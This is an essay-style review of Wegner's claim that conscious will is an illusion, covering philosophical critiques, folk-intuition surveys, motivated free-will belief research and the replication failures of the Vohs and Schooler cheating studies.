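Some of Wegner's statements would threaten free will if it requires conscious control. According to Nahmias, compatibilists and incompatibilists agree on almost everything free will involves, except whether it requires some events to be undetermined. Both generally think that conscious deliberation must affect what people do, and that people must consciously control at least some of their actions while performing them. Neither side can say that we are free if our actions bypass our conscious thoughts.

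People easily confuse determinism with bypassing, in which a person's conscious thoughts and wishes have no effect on what she chooses. Determinism alone doesn't imply this. Suppose a student signs up for a history course because she cares about history. If determinism is true, her interest and her choice both had causes, but she would still have chosen differently if she had cared less about history. If her choice bypassed her conscious thoughts and wishes, she would have signed up however she felt about history.

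Sharlow, a compatibilist, makes a similar contrast. The French scientist Laplace imagined a being that knows the complete present state of the universe and can therefore predict the whole future. Such a being could predict everything we do, but we would still do it consciously. Sharlow argues that if the real causes of our actions are always unconscious, we are more like puppets than like predictable people.

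This threat comes from Wegner's claim about the causes of action. As Nahmias argued in his review of the book, the evidence for that claim is weak, especially for plans and decisions that people make well before they act. The better-supported claim, that the feeling of will is an estimate and sometimes wrong, has a more limited effect on responsibility. A facilitator who types a sentence and believes that a disabled child wrote it does not know what she is doing. Her ignorance may excuse her, but it may not if she had read about the tests and ignored them. Courts and ordinary people have long dealt with such excuses without concluding that nobody is ever responsible.

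### Who the brain is supposed to be fooling

Dennett agreed with much of Wegner's book but objected to its use of the word "we". Wegner had written that we can't keep track of all the influences on our behaviour because "we inhabit an extraordinarily complicated machine". Dennett asked who inhabits it. If there is no ghost inside the brain, there is nobody for the brain to inform or mislead. Wegner also described conscious will as a guide to ourselves and to our moral responsibility, and Dennett asked who was being guided. Dennett had defended this way of talking as a temporary convenience, but he wanted Wegner to say what it stood for.

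The question of who has the illusion matters for responsibility, because "my brain did it, not me" makes sense only if I am something apart from my brain. If I am the whole person, the unconscious processes that led to my action are part of me. Wegner replied that psychologists can hardly write without words like "we" and "I", and that they may eventually need new ways of talking about selves. He was defending his style, but he didn't explain who has the illusion.

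The psychologist Max Velmans accepted even Wegner's stronger claims, and thought that the experience of will represents the processes behind a decision without controlling them. But he added that "we are more than our conscious experiences". When people feel free to accept or refuse something, he argued, they usually are, because their minds have weighed their needs and goals against the likely consequences. The feeling is then a rough but accurate picture of this process. In his view, people remain responsible for the result because the unconscious part of the process is theirs too.

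*Re-conceptualizing free will for the 21st century* (Bonn, 2013) defends a similar view with research on memory. People often combine pieces of different events when they remember, and they use many of the same brain regions to imagine the future. Bonn thinks this lets them come up with new ideas and act on them, mostly without being aware of how. He counts such actions as free because they arise inside the person from a unique set of experiences. In his view, the person didn't start the action only if the self is defined as the part that can tell a story about what it does.

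This is too generous. An obsession also arises inside a person from their unique history, but we don't usually think it makes them free. Velmans's version is better because it requires the unconscious process to weigh options flexibly. It would preserve responsibility even if conscious thoughts do nothing, but only for people willing to give up conscious control. Nahmias is not, and the studies of ordinary opinion suggest that many other people aren't either.

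### Responsibility as a feeling

In *Is the illusion of conscious will an illusion?*, Sternberg (2004) accused Wegner of going beyond his data to make his case more newsworthy. His example was Lee Boyd Malvo, convicted of murder after a series of shootings around Washington, DC, in 2002. Malvo was under the influence of an older man, John Muhammad, and no doubt many other things helped to cause what he did. But Sternberg held that Malvo's conscious will could have stopped him, wherever it came in the chain of causes, and that he was therefore to blame. He asked whether Wegner meant to say that nobody is responsible for anything.

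Wegner did not want to say that his findings undermine responsibility, which he distinguished from causation. Causation is a relation between events of any kind, such as a falling tree and a splash. Responsibility applies only to persons, and he thought that people become persons partly by repeatedly feeling that they have done something. A judge and jury can hold someone responsible for practical purposes, which Wegner called "spectator responsibility", but he thought responsibility has its real effect only when the accused accepts it and feels guilt or shame. Responsibility therefore "exists in the eye of the beholder", and the feeling of will doesn't have to be accurate to create it.

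Wegner's account may explain well how people come to feel responsible, since someone who never felt that they had done anything could hardly feel guilty about it. But feeling responsible is not the same as being responsible. A murderer who feels no guilt is still responsible for the killing, and Wegner's own examples show people feeling responsible for things they didn't cause. He called it inappropriate for someone to feel guilty when they step on a crack in the pavement and their mother hurts her back. That guilt can be inappropriate only if something other than the feeling determines who was responsible. In the voodoo study, participants took some responsibility for a headache that the victim was only pretending to have.

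Wegner allowed that people's sense of responsibility could mislead them about whether they had caused something. But that means responsibility depends at least partly on causation after all.

Sternberg's objection also has a gap, because it relies on the claim that Malvo's conscious will could have stopped him. Someone who believes that conscious will is bypassed would dispute that claim, and Sternberg supported it mainly by appealing to common sense. Wegner was unimpressed, and remarked that, going by common sense, Copernicus should have kept quiet about the centre of the universe.

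### The sceptics' case

Some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible, at least in one important sense. *Free Will*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that the philosophical debate centres on what Derk Pereboom calls *basic desert*. A person who is responsible in this sense deserves praise or blame for what they did, whether or not praising or blaming them would do any good.

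Pereboom argues that people lack the control this would require. If determinism is true, their choices result from factors they never controlled, such as their genes and upbringing. If determinism is false, some choices depend partly on chance, and chance doesn't give anyone more control. People might have enough control if they could cause their choices without anything causing them to do so, but Pereboom thinks our best physical theories give us no reason to believe they can.

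Pereboom supports the first part of this argument with four stories in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists are manipulating Plum's brain to make him reason selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life and then left him alone. In the third, his community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist. In the last, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Each time, Plum thinks it over and acts on his own desires, as compatibilists usually require for responsibility. Most people say that the manipulated Plum is not to blame. Pereboom finds no difference between one story and the next that would make Plum blameworthy, so he concludes that the ordinary Plum isn't to blame either. Compatibilists reply that one of the differences does matter, or that Plum is responsible even when scientists have interfered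 with him.

Gregg Caruso agrees with Pereboom about basic desert and has worked out what this view would mean for criminal justice. A government may isolate someone with a dangerous infection, although they don't deserve it, because other people have a right to protection. Caruso thinks it may detain dangerous offenders for the same reason. But he thinks it must treat them no more harshly than safety requires, and should try to remove the causes of crime.

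Almost none of this relies on Wegner. Nothing in the stories bypasses Plum's conscious deliberation, which leads him to kill, and the argument would work just as well if the feeling of will were never mistaken. Caruso has used research like Wegner's to explain why people *feel* free, but his case against basic desert doesn't need it. Nahmias, who rejects the sceptics' conclusion, says science adds nothing to this kind of argument, except perhaps to make the causes of our choices more vivid.

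Other sceptics also reject free will for reasons that don't depend on Wegner's evidence. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *On the Incommensurability of Feeling and Doing*, says that free will is "much more profoundly illusory" than any of the phenomena in Wegner's book. In *Eddy Nahmias* (2012), a reply to Nahmias on the blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne compares people to a computer that gives different outputs for different inputs. He grants that philosophers can define free will so that such a machine has it, but he doesn't think this makes either the machine or us free. Both object to the idea that a caused choice can be free.

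### What people think free will needs

Scientists often claim to refute free will as ordinary people understand it. Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen, for example, described the ordinary idea as "implicitly dualist and libertarian", meaning it involves a mind separate from the brain and choices that are not determined. Researchers have tested such claims by asking people how they understand free will.

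In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson report a survey of 330 people chosen to represent the US population. Of these, 82 per cent agreed that each person has a non-physical essence, but only 30 per cent agreed that people would lack free will if they turned out to have no souls. And 74 per cent thought that people could have free will even if scientists discovered all the laws that govern human behaviour.

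Nahmias and Thompson also gave students a story about a woman called Jill, who wears a brain scanner in a light cap for a month. By watching her brain activity, neuroscientists predict every decision she makes before she is aware of it, including how she votes. She sometimes tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. They can't alter anything in her brain. Of 147 students, 122 passed the checks on whether they had read carefully, and these were their answers:

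| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Jill voted for Governor of her own free will | 91% |
| Jill was responsible for how she voted | 90% |
| If this technology existed, people would not have free will | 12% |
| If this technology existed, people would not be morally responsible | 19% |

Some students may have gone on thinking that Jill could have surprised the scientists, despite what the story said, and Nahmias and Thompson acknowledge that they can't be sure how people read it. It also matters that the scientists only watched Jill. *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (2014), by Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter, reports that most people see no threat to free will in such predictions unless the predictions also suggest that someone could manipulate the person.

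Whether people think determinism rules out free will can depend on how researchers describe the causes of behaviour. Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran described deterministic worlds to people. Most said that the inhabitants could be free and responsible when the description mentioned thoughts and desires, but not when it mentioned only brain states and chemicals. Nahmias thinks that people took the second description to mean that thoughts and desires make no difference, and that they were objecting to this bypassing of the mind rather than to determinism. In his research, people who denied that anyone in a deterministic world could be free typically also said that the inhabitants' beliefs and decisions had no effect on what they did.

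Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe dispute this explanation. They have argued that people err instead when they call a determined agent responsible, and that people do this because a particular crime has aroused their emotions. All the research Nahmias knew of found that people attribute more freedom to a specific person doing a specific thing than to people in general.

In a pilot study, Nahmias gave 152 people a report of an imaginary experiment in which a scanner predicted students' course choices with 70 per cent accuracy. One version had the headline "Neuroscientists Discover that Free Will is an Illusion" and quoted a scientist who compared us to a spectator watching a play. After reading it, 63 per cent said that the experiment provided evidence against free will. In the other version, the scientist said that the same results helped explain how conscious deliberation works. Only 16 per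 cent of those readers saw evidence against free will, and 68 per cent saw evidence for it. The spectator comparison illustrates bypassing, so the result fits Nahmias's explanation, but readers may also have just believed the scientist.

Joshua Shepherd tested the role of consciousness more directly in experiments published in 2012. People tended to judge behaviour free when conscious states caused it, even deterministically, and unfree when unconscious states caused it. If these answers are typical, few people would be satisfied with Velmans's proposal that our unconscious processes are enough to make us free.

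Woolfolk, Doris and Darley found that people blame a man more for a killing he was forced to commit if he wanted to do it. His wishes affected how much people blamed him even when a drug compelled him to obey, so that his action bypassed those wishes.

That doesn't mean people thought he was free. Alfred Mele also asked about a drug that forces people to comply, and 79 per cent of his participants said someone under its influence would not have free will. People may regard the man as unfree and still think worse of him for welcoming what he had to do. Judgements of blame therefore don't reliably show what people think freedom requires.

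### "My brain made me do it"

If people think of themselves as separate from their brains, as Dennett thought Wegner's language implied, they might blame a defendant less when a report blames his brain. *Does It Matter Whether You or Your Brain Did It?* (Maoz, Sita and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a story about Jim, who hits Bob with his car. In every version, a brain area associated with aggression was unusually active. Half the participants read that "Jim's brain makes him have aggressive feelings" and that he struggles with his brain. The others read that Jim has aggressive feelings and struggles with himself. Other details made Jim look clearly guilty, clearly innocent or somewhere in between. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that he was guilty of assault with intent to kill.

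| Experiment | Participants | Guilt, "his brain" wording | Guilt, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: car | 609 | 4.28 | 4.56 |
| 2: a similar case with a falling flowerpot | 1,897 | 3.34 | 3.28 |
| 3: car again | 1,810 | 4.09 | 4.15 |

The difference in the first experiment was barely statistically significant (p = .036), and the prison sentences people recommended didn't differ. Maoz and colleagues then ran two much larger preregistered experiments, and the effect disappeared. In the repeat of the car story, the results made it about 15 times more likely that the wording had no effect than that it had one. The researchers excluded most of the 6,537 participants in the second experiment under very strict rules, but including them didn't change the conclusion.

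These experiments compared two ways of describing the same brain, so they don't show that evidence about the brain doesn't affect blame. Maoz and colleagues cite other research in which mock jurors were less likely to choose life imprisonment when the defence presented such evidence. The wording of the experiments also didn't suggest that Jim's conscious thoughts had no effect on his actions. In the guilty version, he shouts that he is going to kill Bob just before he hits him, and most readers would take that as a sign that he meant to, whatever they had read about his brain.

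## Why people resist the claim

The people who judged Jim gave much the same verdict whether he or his brain was blamed in the story. Some of Wegner's fellow scholars reacted far less calmly to the claim that their own conscious will was an illusion. Twenty-three commentaries on his book by psychologists, philosophers and neuroscientists appeared in 2004 alongside his reply. Wegner had learned to expect trouble because his talks led to lively exchanges and "the occasional rugburn". He therefore began ending them with his two lists of what people might have heard (including that life on earth is over) and what he had meant.

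### "The end of the world"

John Kihlstrom called Wegner's thesis "an unwarrantable impertinence". He took the phrase from William James, who in 1890 had applied it to the theory that people are automata who happen to be conscious. James left room to change his mind by adding "in the present state of psychology". Kihlstrom thought the theory was no better supported more than a century later.

In his 2002 review, Nahmias recalled Freud's remark that science had struck three blows at human self-love. Copernicus showed that we are not at the centre of the universe, Darwin that we are not the pinnacle of creation, and Freud himself that we are not masters of our own minds. Nahmias suggested that Wegner might have struck a fourth, knockout blow. He ended by quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had written in a related debate that if his wanting something isn't what makes him reach for it,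 then nearly everything he believes is false "and it's the end of the world".

Wegner quoted this passage in his reply as proof that he hadn't been joking about his audiences, and called such language "shrill invective". But he cut the sentence beginning "Were it otherwise", which introduced Fodor's words. Nahmias had just written that the book did not decisively challenge the belief that conscious thoughts often affect what we do, and he was describing what would follow if it had. He thought the book had done that belief little damage.

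Many of the commentators were not alarmed. By Wegner's rough count, 12 commentaries agreed that conscious will is an illusion, 10 disagreed and one was undecided. George Mandler had few objections to the thesis and thought psychologists had been making the same argument for about a century. The count overstates the agreement, though, because Wegner counted Jack and Robbins as agreeing, and they had called his thesis "not just wrong" but an impediment to progress.

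### How the feeling comes to support a self

Wegner thought that the fiercest objections had "an emotional basis", which he traced to the feeling of will itself. Many times a day, people think of getting a coffee or checking their e-mail and then do it. When they ask themselves how their actions come about, they are more likely to remember these occasions than the times they ate from a bowl of snacks without noticing.

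Absent-minded snacking doesn't seem to need an author. But when an action feels willed, Wegner wrote, "there must have been an 'I' who did it." Each willed action adds evidence for this "I", and eventually the person has a lasting idea of themselves as someone who does things. Wegner thought that every child goes through this change, from an organism that behaves to a person who acts. In his account, the mind uses the feeling of will to build the self, rather than the self existing first and producing the feeling.

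If that is right, someone who hears that the feeling is only an estimate may conclude that the self is only an estimate too. Wegner thought this was why people's discomfort ranges "from uneasiness to pure existential dread". He granted that his proposal may "feel like a death threat to our intuitions about our selves", but argued that it is no more threatening than being told that our selves have not always existed. Birth implies a time without a self, just as death does, yet few people worry about the years before they were born.

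Wegner contrasted will with joy. If scientists explained the brain circuits that produce joy, few people would complain that they could no longer feel or trust it. He thought will is different because it helps create the self.

A simpler explanation for the difference is that Wegner told people their feeling of will was an illusion, while a scientist who explains joy doesn't tell joyful people they are mistaken about anything. An explanation can undermine joy just as much if it contradicts what the joy seemed to be about. If you are overjoyed at a friend's recovery and then learn that someone drugged your coffee, you may trust your joy less. If nobody called the feeling of will an illusion, people might mind an explanation of it as little as they mind an explanation of joy. The pilot study with two headlines gives this some support, because far more readers saw evidence against free will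 when a scientist presented the same results as showing an illusion. But the study didn't measure how threatened readers felt.

Zuriff objected on different grounds. He thought that Wegner assumes a self that watches its thoughts and actions and then infers that it caused them. But if the inference creates the self, the self can't have been there to make it. Wegner could answer that authorship processing, which is not a person, makes the inference. This answer makes the account coherent, but his experiments don't test it. They measured how far people felt they had caused arm movements, headaches and cursor stops, not whether people's sense of being someone grew or shrank. The account also seems to predict that people who rarely have a strong feeling of willing their actions would find his claim less disturbing, but Wegner cited no evidence on this.

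### What an explanation seems to take away

In *Self is Magic*, Wegner suggested that people also resist the claim because explaining something seems to make it less valuable. They fear that scientists will find "the trolls operating the machinery in the dungeon" and that the magic of the self will vanish, as a joke stops being funny when someone explains it.

Wegner cited a 1980 study by Seligman, Fazio and Zanna in which people who had explained why they loved their partner then rated their love lower than people who had given no explanation. He also cited research on evil, where psychologists who study murderers worry that explaining cruelty makes it seem normal and so looks like condoning it. A 2005 study he cited, by Preston and Epley, found that people valued a belief less after explaining it, but more after using it to explain other things.

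The study of love supports Wegner's point less than his description suggests. Its title refers to the "salience of extrinsic rewards", which are the advantages a relationship brings. Thinking about these advantages could weaken people's feelings even if other kinds of explanation would not.

Preston and Epley's finding is more relevant because Wegner's theory takes a belief that seems to explain most of what people do and turns it into something that needs explaining. Wegner noted that belief in free will is easy to use as an explanation but hard to explain. People can easily describe what someone with free will might choose, but they struggle to say why free will would lead that person to choose fried dumplings over salad. Still, Preston and Epley's participants gave the explanations themselves, and people may react differently when a psychologist does it for them.

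Wegner doubted that explanations do lasting damage. Listing their reasons for being together doesn't usually make couples part. Defendants who offer an explanation for a crime, such as insanity, usually don't escape punishment, and some are confined in worse conditions than if a court had found them guilty.

Wegner thought that people fear being controlled by others more than they fear having causes inside them. Suppose you have decided to order halibut in a restaurant, but someone else at the table orders it first. You may feel "scooped" and choose another dish to avoid seeming to copy them, even though you had made up your own mind. Research by Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter suggests the same, since most of their participants minded predictions of their choices only if someone might also manipulate them.

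But the fear of being controlled by someone else doesn't obviously apply to Wegner's theory, which attributes our actions to unconscious processes in our own brains. Those processes would seem like an outside force only to someone who thinks of their brain as separate from themselves, a habit Dennett found in Wegner's own use of "we".

Pictures of the brain may encourage that habit. Psychologists had offered deterministic theories of behaviour for decades, but Wegner thought brain scans were changing people's intuitions about the will more than those theories had. The novelist Tom Wolfe wrote an essay called *Sorry, but your soul just died* after attending a neuroscience conference. In 2002, as Nahmias reports, Wolfe told graduating students at Duke University that, according to neuroscience, their idea that they had a soul, a self or free will was "just an illusion". Nahmias thought most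 people worry much more about claims like this than about determinism as philosophers define it.

### Why the feeling survives the explanation

Wegner also thought that people had little to fear, because no explanation could make the feeling of will go away. He compared the feeling to a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard of two tables set at different angles. The table on the left looks longer, but if you cut out one tabletop and lay it on the other, they match exactly. People who know this still see the left one as longer. Wegner reported that "It feels like I'm doing things," even though he had spent years studying the illusion of will, written a book about it and taught seminars on it.

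Wegner thought the feeling of conscious will persists because a thought that matches an action can outweigh even good evidence that something else caused it. He also considered whether the feeling lasts only because it recurs so often. Someone who has seen through it while fetching a coffee will think of checking the weather a moment later, walk to the window and feel it again. He found this explanation less convincing, because repetition alone should weaken the effect, as it does with a joke.

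The experiments he relied on don't show nearly that strong an effect. People who watched the helper's arms gave ratings near the bottom of the scale, whereas everyone who looks at Shepard's tables sees the difference at once. The comparator model better explains why the feeling persists. If part of the feeling comes from a match between predicted and sensed movement, that part will return with every ordinary movement, whatever the person believes about free will.

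Wegner concluded that worrying about the effects of determinist thinking on morality or the law "doesn't make a whole lot of sense", because the illusion is not going to disappear. This doesn't follow, because beliefs can change while a feeling stays the same. Someone who has measured Shepard's tables still sees one as longer but no longer believes that it is. A juror might still feel her own will just as vividly but stop believing that criminals deserve to suffer. People who worry about courts and morals are mostly worried about what others will believe.

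### Moral and religious fears

People often assign blame by asking whether someone meant to do what they did. Wegner gave the example of leaving ice cream out to melt. The people you live with will be much angrier if you say you consciously willed it than if you say you didn't. Juries also treat a shooter differently if they accept that the shot was not willed. Anyone who doubts that the feeling of will is reliable may therefore wonder how else to assign blame.

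Young (2005), in *The short- and long-term consequences of believing an illusion*, feared that people would give up personal responsibility. Those who think their environment made them act could blame it for their failures, crimes and sins. He noticed that people are less willing to accept that the environment also deserves the credit when they succeed or do good.

Young's religious worry was that denying free will conflicts with most contemporary religious thought, since most faiths hold people responsible for what they do and describe a God who punishes sins and rewards good deeds. Young asked, "Is this a battle that Wegner wishes to fight?" Wegner answered the moral worry by arguing that the feeling of will makes people accept responsibility. He dismissed the religious worry as part of the same "hand-wringing" and said nothing more about it.

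Religious thinkers, however, have disagreed about free will. Ryan Tweney and Amy Wachholtz pointed out in their commentary that Jonathan Edwards, a strict Calvinist, argued against an autonomous free will in 1754. He thought it was incompatible with God's power over everything that happens. In his example, a drunkard drinks if drinking seems the greatest good at that moment, and abstains if abstaining does. Edwards still thought that people deserved praise and blame. Opponents such as Catharine Beecher replied that people are directly conscious of their own effort when they exert their will, and that this consciousness could not be an illusion. Wegner's theory contradicts Beecher, but a follower of Edwards could accept it fairly easily.

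Young argued that because the social and religious stakes are so high, the evidence for Wegner's thesis must be correspondingly strong. The consequences of a claim have no bearing on whether it is true, but they do matter when deciding whether to act on it. A government, for example, should want very good evidence before it rewrites its criminal law. By the same principle, anyone who wants to make criminals suffer on the grounds that they freely chose their crimes should have strong evidence that the choice was free. *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (2022), a meta-analysis, found no evidence that weakening people's belief in free will causes the harms Young feared.

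### Believing in free will in order to punish

William James thought the science of his day pointed to determinism, and this left him deeply depressed. According to Tweney and Wachholtz, he recovered by deciding in 1870 that his first act of free will would be to believe in it.

Clark, Luguri and colleagues (2014) proposed a more widespread motive in *Free to punish*. They suggested that people believe in free will partly because they want to hold wrongdoers responsible. The desire to blame someone would then influence whether people think that person acted freely, as well as resulting from that judgment.

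In the first of five studies, people reported stronger belief in free will after considering an immoral action than after considering a neutral one. The second suggested that a stronger wish to punish explained the difference. In the third, the researchers led students to think that someone in their class had cheated, and the students' belief in free will rose. The fifth found stronger belief in countries with more crime, though countries differ in so many ways that this comparison proves little.

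The fourth study bears most directly on how people respond to Wegner. After reading about other people's immoral behaviour, participants saw less merit in research that argued against free will. If that result is reliable, readers who have just been thinking about a murder will be harder to persuade than other readers who see the same evidence.

Peter Ditto, one of the researchers, told the Yale Daily News that people feel pressure to assign responsibility because "blaming people allows you to punish people", which helps societies cooperate. Clark reports in her dissertation, *A motivated account of free will belief*, that belief in free will also reduced the distress people felt about punishing. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre raised the worry that this belief might lead people to excuse their own harshness and courts to impose overly severe sentences.

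Monroe and Ysidron (2019) tried to reproduce Clark and colleagues' findings in two exact replications and one close replication. They found no consistent evidence that thinking about immoral behaviour strengthens people's general belief in free will. But they did reproduce the finding that people attribute more free will to a particular person who behaves immorally than to one who does something neutral.

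Monroe and Ysidron thought that even this result had nothing to do with punishment, because people infer free will whenever someone breaks a norm, whether the behaviour is good, bad or just strange. Most people return a lost wallet or walk past a fountain, so someone who keeps the wallet or dances in the fountain seems to have made more of a choice. Monroe and Ysidron's final experiment supported this explanation.

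In reply, Clark, Winegard and Shariff (2019) reported 14 new studies with 4,014 participants in *Motivated free will belief*. In eight of them, people rated the immoral behaviour as no more unusual than the comparison behaviour, or even as less unusual. The immoral behaviour still led to stronger belief in free will and higher ratings of the wrongdoer's freedom, which the norm-breaking explanation can't easily account for.

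The published version, *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021), also includes meta-analyses. The average correlation was .25 for how much free will people attributed to a particular person, and .13 for their general belief in free will. If two groups are equal in size and their scores follow bell curves, a correlation of .25 means that a randomly chosen person who had considered the immoral behaviour would score higher than one who had not about 64 times in 100. With a correlation of .13, this would happen about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The paper describes the evidence as supportive but "not dispositive", which seems fair.

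General belief in free will matters more here than belief about one wrongdoer's, because Wegner's thesis is about everyone's will. The desire to punish has too small an effect on that general belief to explain why so many people hold it. Most of Wegner's critics were also discussing hypnosis and Ouija boards, which give people little reason to want to punish anyone. Sternberg is the exception, since he built his case around a convicted murderer, but one example can't show what motivated him.

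### Newer research on motives

Later studies have looked at how moral views affect judgements about freedom. *Political differences in free will belief are associated with differences in moralization* reports that conservatives, in the American sense, believe in free will more strongly than liberals. In a sample of 14,707 people, this difference was linked to conservatives' stronger view that people should answer for bad behaviour. But when both groups thought an action equally wrong, they attributed equal freedom to the person who did it, and when conservatives thought it less wrong than liberals did, they attributed less, so neither group seems to have a fixed view of how free people are.

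Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019) argue in *Forget the folk* that people have no single intuition about whether free will is compatible with determinism, and that they say it is when they want to preserve moral responsibility. In one study, participants also evaluated information about primates' abilities in a way that favoured human free will. This offers another explanation for the surveys in which most people said that determinism leaves free will intact. Nahmias took those answers to show what people think freedom requires, but some participants may have been protecting their right to blame others.

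Most research on whether believers in free will are more punitive has used North American participants. Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026) surveyed 8,917 people for *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*. Participants read about ten minor wrongs, such as keeping too much change or denting a parked car and driving off, and rated from 1 to 7 how much each wrongdoer deserved punishment. Within the same country, people whose belief in free will was one standard deviation stronger gave ratings about 0.11 points higher. The difference is small, and the survey can't show which attitude came first. Walton and colleagues mostly discuss how belief in free will might make people harsher, but harsh people might find the belief more attractive, as the 2014 studies suggested.

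People may need a general belief in free will less than this theory implies. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) concluded in *Not the free will worth looking for* that general beliefs about free will do not influence people's moral judgements. If so, someone who wants to punish a thief has no practical need to defend free will in the abstract, though they may still think they do.

Belief in free will might also be attractive for a reason unrelated to punishment. PsyPost's *People who believe in free will tend to feel more positive* describes research in which each extra point on a scale of belief was associated with 15 per cent higher odds of reporting positive feelings. A second study found a similar pattern in five European countries. Cheerful people may find it easier to believe that they are free, but if the belief makes people feel better, they have a reason to resist attacks on it.

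### Explaining critics and answering them

None of this shows that Wegner's critics are wrong. People can have a strong motive for believing something true, and a bad argument can upset them. Kihlstrom's remark about impertinence came at the end of an argument that hypnosis and Ouija boards show voluntary actions that feel involuntary, and that it does not follow that actions that feel voluntary are not voluntary. Nahmias objected to the same gap between the evidence and the conclusion. Explaining the critics' emotions does not answer this objection, because Wegner had to either close the gap or give up the conclusion.

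Wegner later addressed his critics' arguments in his reply, where he said that thought can of course cause action. This suggests that many of them were resisting a claim he did not mean to make. Their misunderstanding was reasonable, because near the end of the book he listed our impressions that we have selves and minds and cause what we do, and wrote that it is "sobering and ultimately accurate to call all this an illusion". A reader doesn't need a hidden motive to find that threatening. Nahmias thought that Wegner couldn't consistently tell people that their agency is an illusion and then assure them that little would change.

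Some critics attributed Wegner's position to his motives too. Kihlstrom thought the evidence was so weak that the reason for the thesis must lie in theory, "or perhaps in ideology". He saw it as part of a fashion in social psychology for treating people as products of their surroundings. Nahmias suggested that Wegner might have made his thesis more threatening to make it more exciting, and Sternberg similarly accused him of making it newsworthy. These remarks have the same weakness as Wegner's remarks about his critics, because a fashionable or exciting claim can be true.

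Sceptics about free will could have other motives. A psychologist whose job is to find the causes of behaviour has a professional interest in there being no uncaused chooser. People who dislike harsh punishment may welcome a theory that seems to undermine it. Others may want relief from guilt. Walton and colleagues cite experiments in which people became more forgiving of themselves and others after their belief in free will was weakened.

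Wegner came close to admitting that people's earlier views help explain support for his claim as well as resistance to it. When he sorted the commentators into camps, he noted that many had taken the side their earlier work would predict. Kihlstrom had already given conscious will a role in his theory of hypnosis, while Dennett and Velmans had been defending views like Wegner's for years.

Researchers could test believers in free will and sceptics in the same way, by showing them an invented experiment, telling half of each group that it supported free will and the other half that it refuted it, and asking everyone to rate the method. The 2014 study of people who had read about immoral behaviour measured only how they judged research against free will. If sceptics were as hard on research supporting free will as believers were on research against it, neither group could use the other's bias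 as a reason to dismiss its arguments.

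## What happens when people are told that free will is an illusion

Young feared that people who stopped believing in free will would stop taking responsibility for their actions. Wegner expected little to change, because they would still feel that they willed what they did. Both could be right, since people might behave worse while their actions felt the same. Most experiments have tested Young's prediction by having people read a text that argues against free will and then observing their behavior.

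Wegner dismissed worries about telling people that free will is an illusion, citing a chapter by Azim Shariff, Jonathan Schooler and Kathleen Vohs. Vohs and Schooler soon published the experiments that made those worries famous.

### The cheating experiments

*The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008) reported two experiments. In the first, 30 students read one of two passages from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. In one, Crick claimed that most scientists now regard free will as an illusion. The other was about consciousness and did not discuss free will. The students then did 20 sums in their heads. The experimenter told them that, because of a fault, the computer would show each answer unless they pressed the space bar. The experimenter also said that nobody would know whether they had pressed it, but the computer counted the presses.

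Students who had read the passage against free will let the answer appear on 14.0 of the 20 sums on average, compared with 9.7 for the others. They also reported weaker belief in free will. Vohs and Schooler gave the difference in cheating as p < .01, although their published averages and spreads imply a p of about .02. They recognised that a student who did nothing was counted as cheating, so the passage might have made people passive rather than dishonest.

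The second experiment tested active cheating among 119 students. Some spent a minute on each of 15 statements against free will, such as the claim that people are "biological computers". Others read statements in favour of it, such as "Avoiding temptation requires that I exert my free will", or neutral facts about subjects like sugar cane. They then took a 15-question test that paid $1 for each correct answer. The experimenter said she had to leave for a meeting and asked them to mark their own answers, shred the sheets and take their money from an envelope. In two other conditions, the experimenter marked the test herself.

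Students who had read the statements against free will and paid themselves took more money than the rest. However, the researchers knew only the total taken by each group of two to five students, so one student who cheated heavily could raise the average for the whole group. In the published paper, the difference between the five conditions was significant (p < .01). In a corrected version, Vohs and Schooler give p = .068 for the same test, although the students who had read the statements against free will and paid themselves still took significantly more than everyone else (p = .01). The new figures are what one would expect if they had counted each group once rather than each member separately.

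Vohs and Schooler warned against making too much of their results, since they had measured only minor cheating and a belief in determinism might also make people more compassionate. But they wrote that if messages denying free will make people behave unethically, it becomes imperative to find ways of "insulating the public against this danger." Other researchers then reported that similar texts made people more aggressive, more prejudiced and less helpful.

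### Attempts to repeat the result

Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla repeated the first experiment for a project that tried to reproduce 100 psychology studies, and found that the passage against free will had no effect on cheating. Perhaps their participants had found Crick's argument too hard to follow, or the questionnaire about free will was too unreliable. In *Many Labs 5*, Buttrick, Aczel and colleagues (2020) tested these explanations by giving 621 people either the earlier team's materials or an easier text with a better questionnaire.

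The improvements made no difference. Overall, the texts against free will did not detectably change people's belief in it (*d* = 0.064, where *d* is the difference between groups in standard deviations) or their cheating (*d* = 0.076). The confidence interval for cheating ran from −0.08 to 0.22, far below the original effect of about 0.88. Without a detectable change in belief, the experiment can't show what happens when people stop believing in free will. But participants who already believed in it less were no more likely to cheat.

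Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues ran five online studies with Americans for *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020). In three of them, participants took a 15-question test with pencil and paper, saw the correct answers and reported their own scores. The ten highest scorers would receive $10. In the table, a negative *d* means that people who read a text arguing against free will believed in free will less than those who read a neutral text.

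| Study | Participants | Reading matter | Belief in free will (*d*) | Average score claimed after reading against free will | Average score claimed after neutral reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | Statements | +0.23 | No test | No test |
| 2 | 283 | Crick's passages | −0.01 | 9.52 | 10.34 |
| 3 | 268 | Crick's passages | −0.17 | 9.78 | 10.08 |
| 4 | 804 | Statements | −0.13 | No test | No test |
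| 5 | 982 | Statements | −0.15 | 9.88 | 10.11 |

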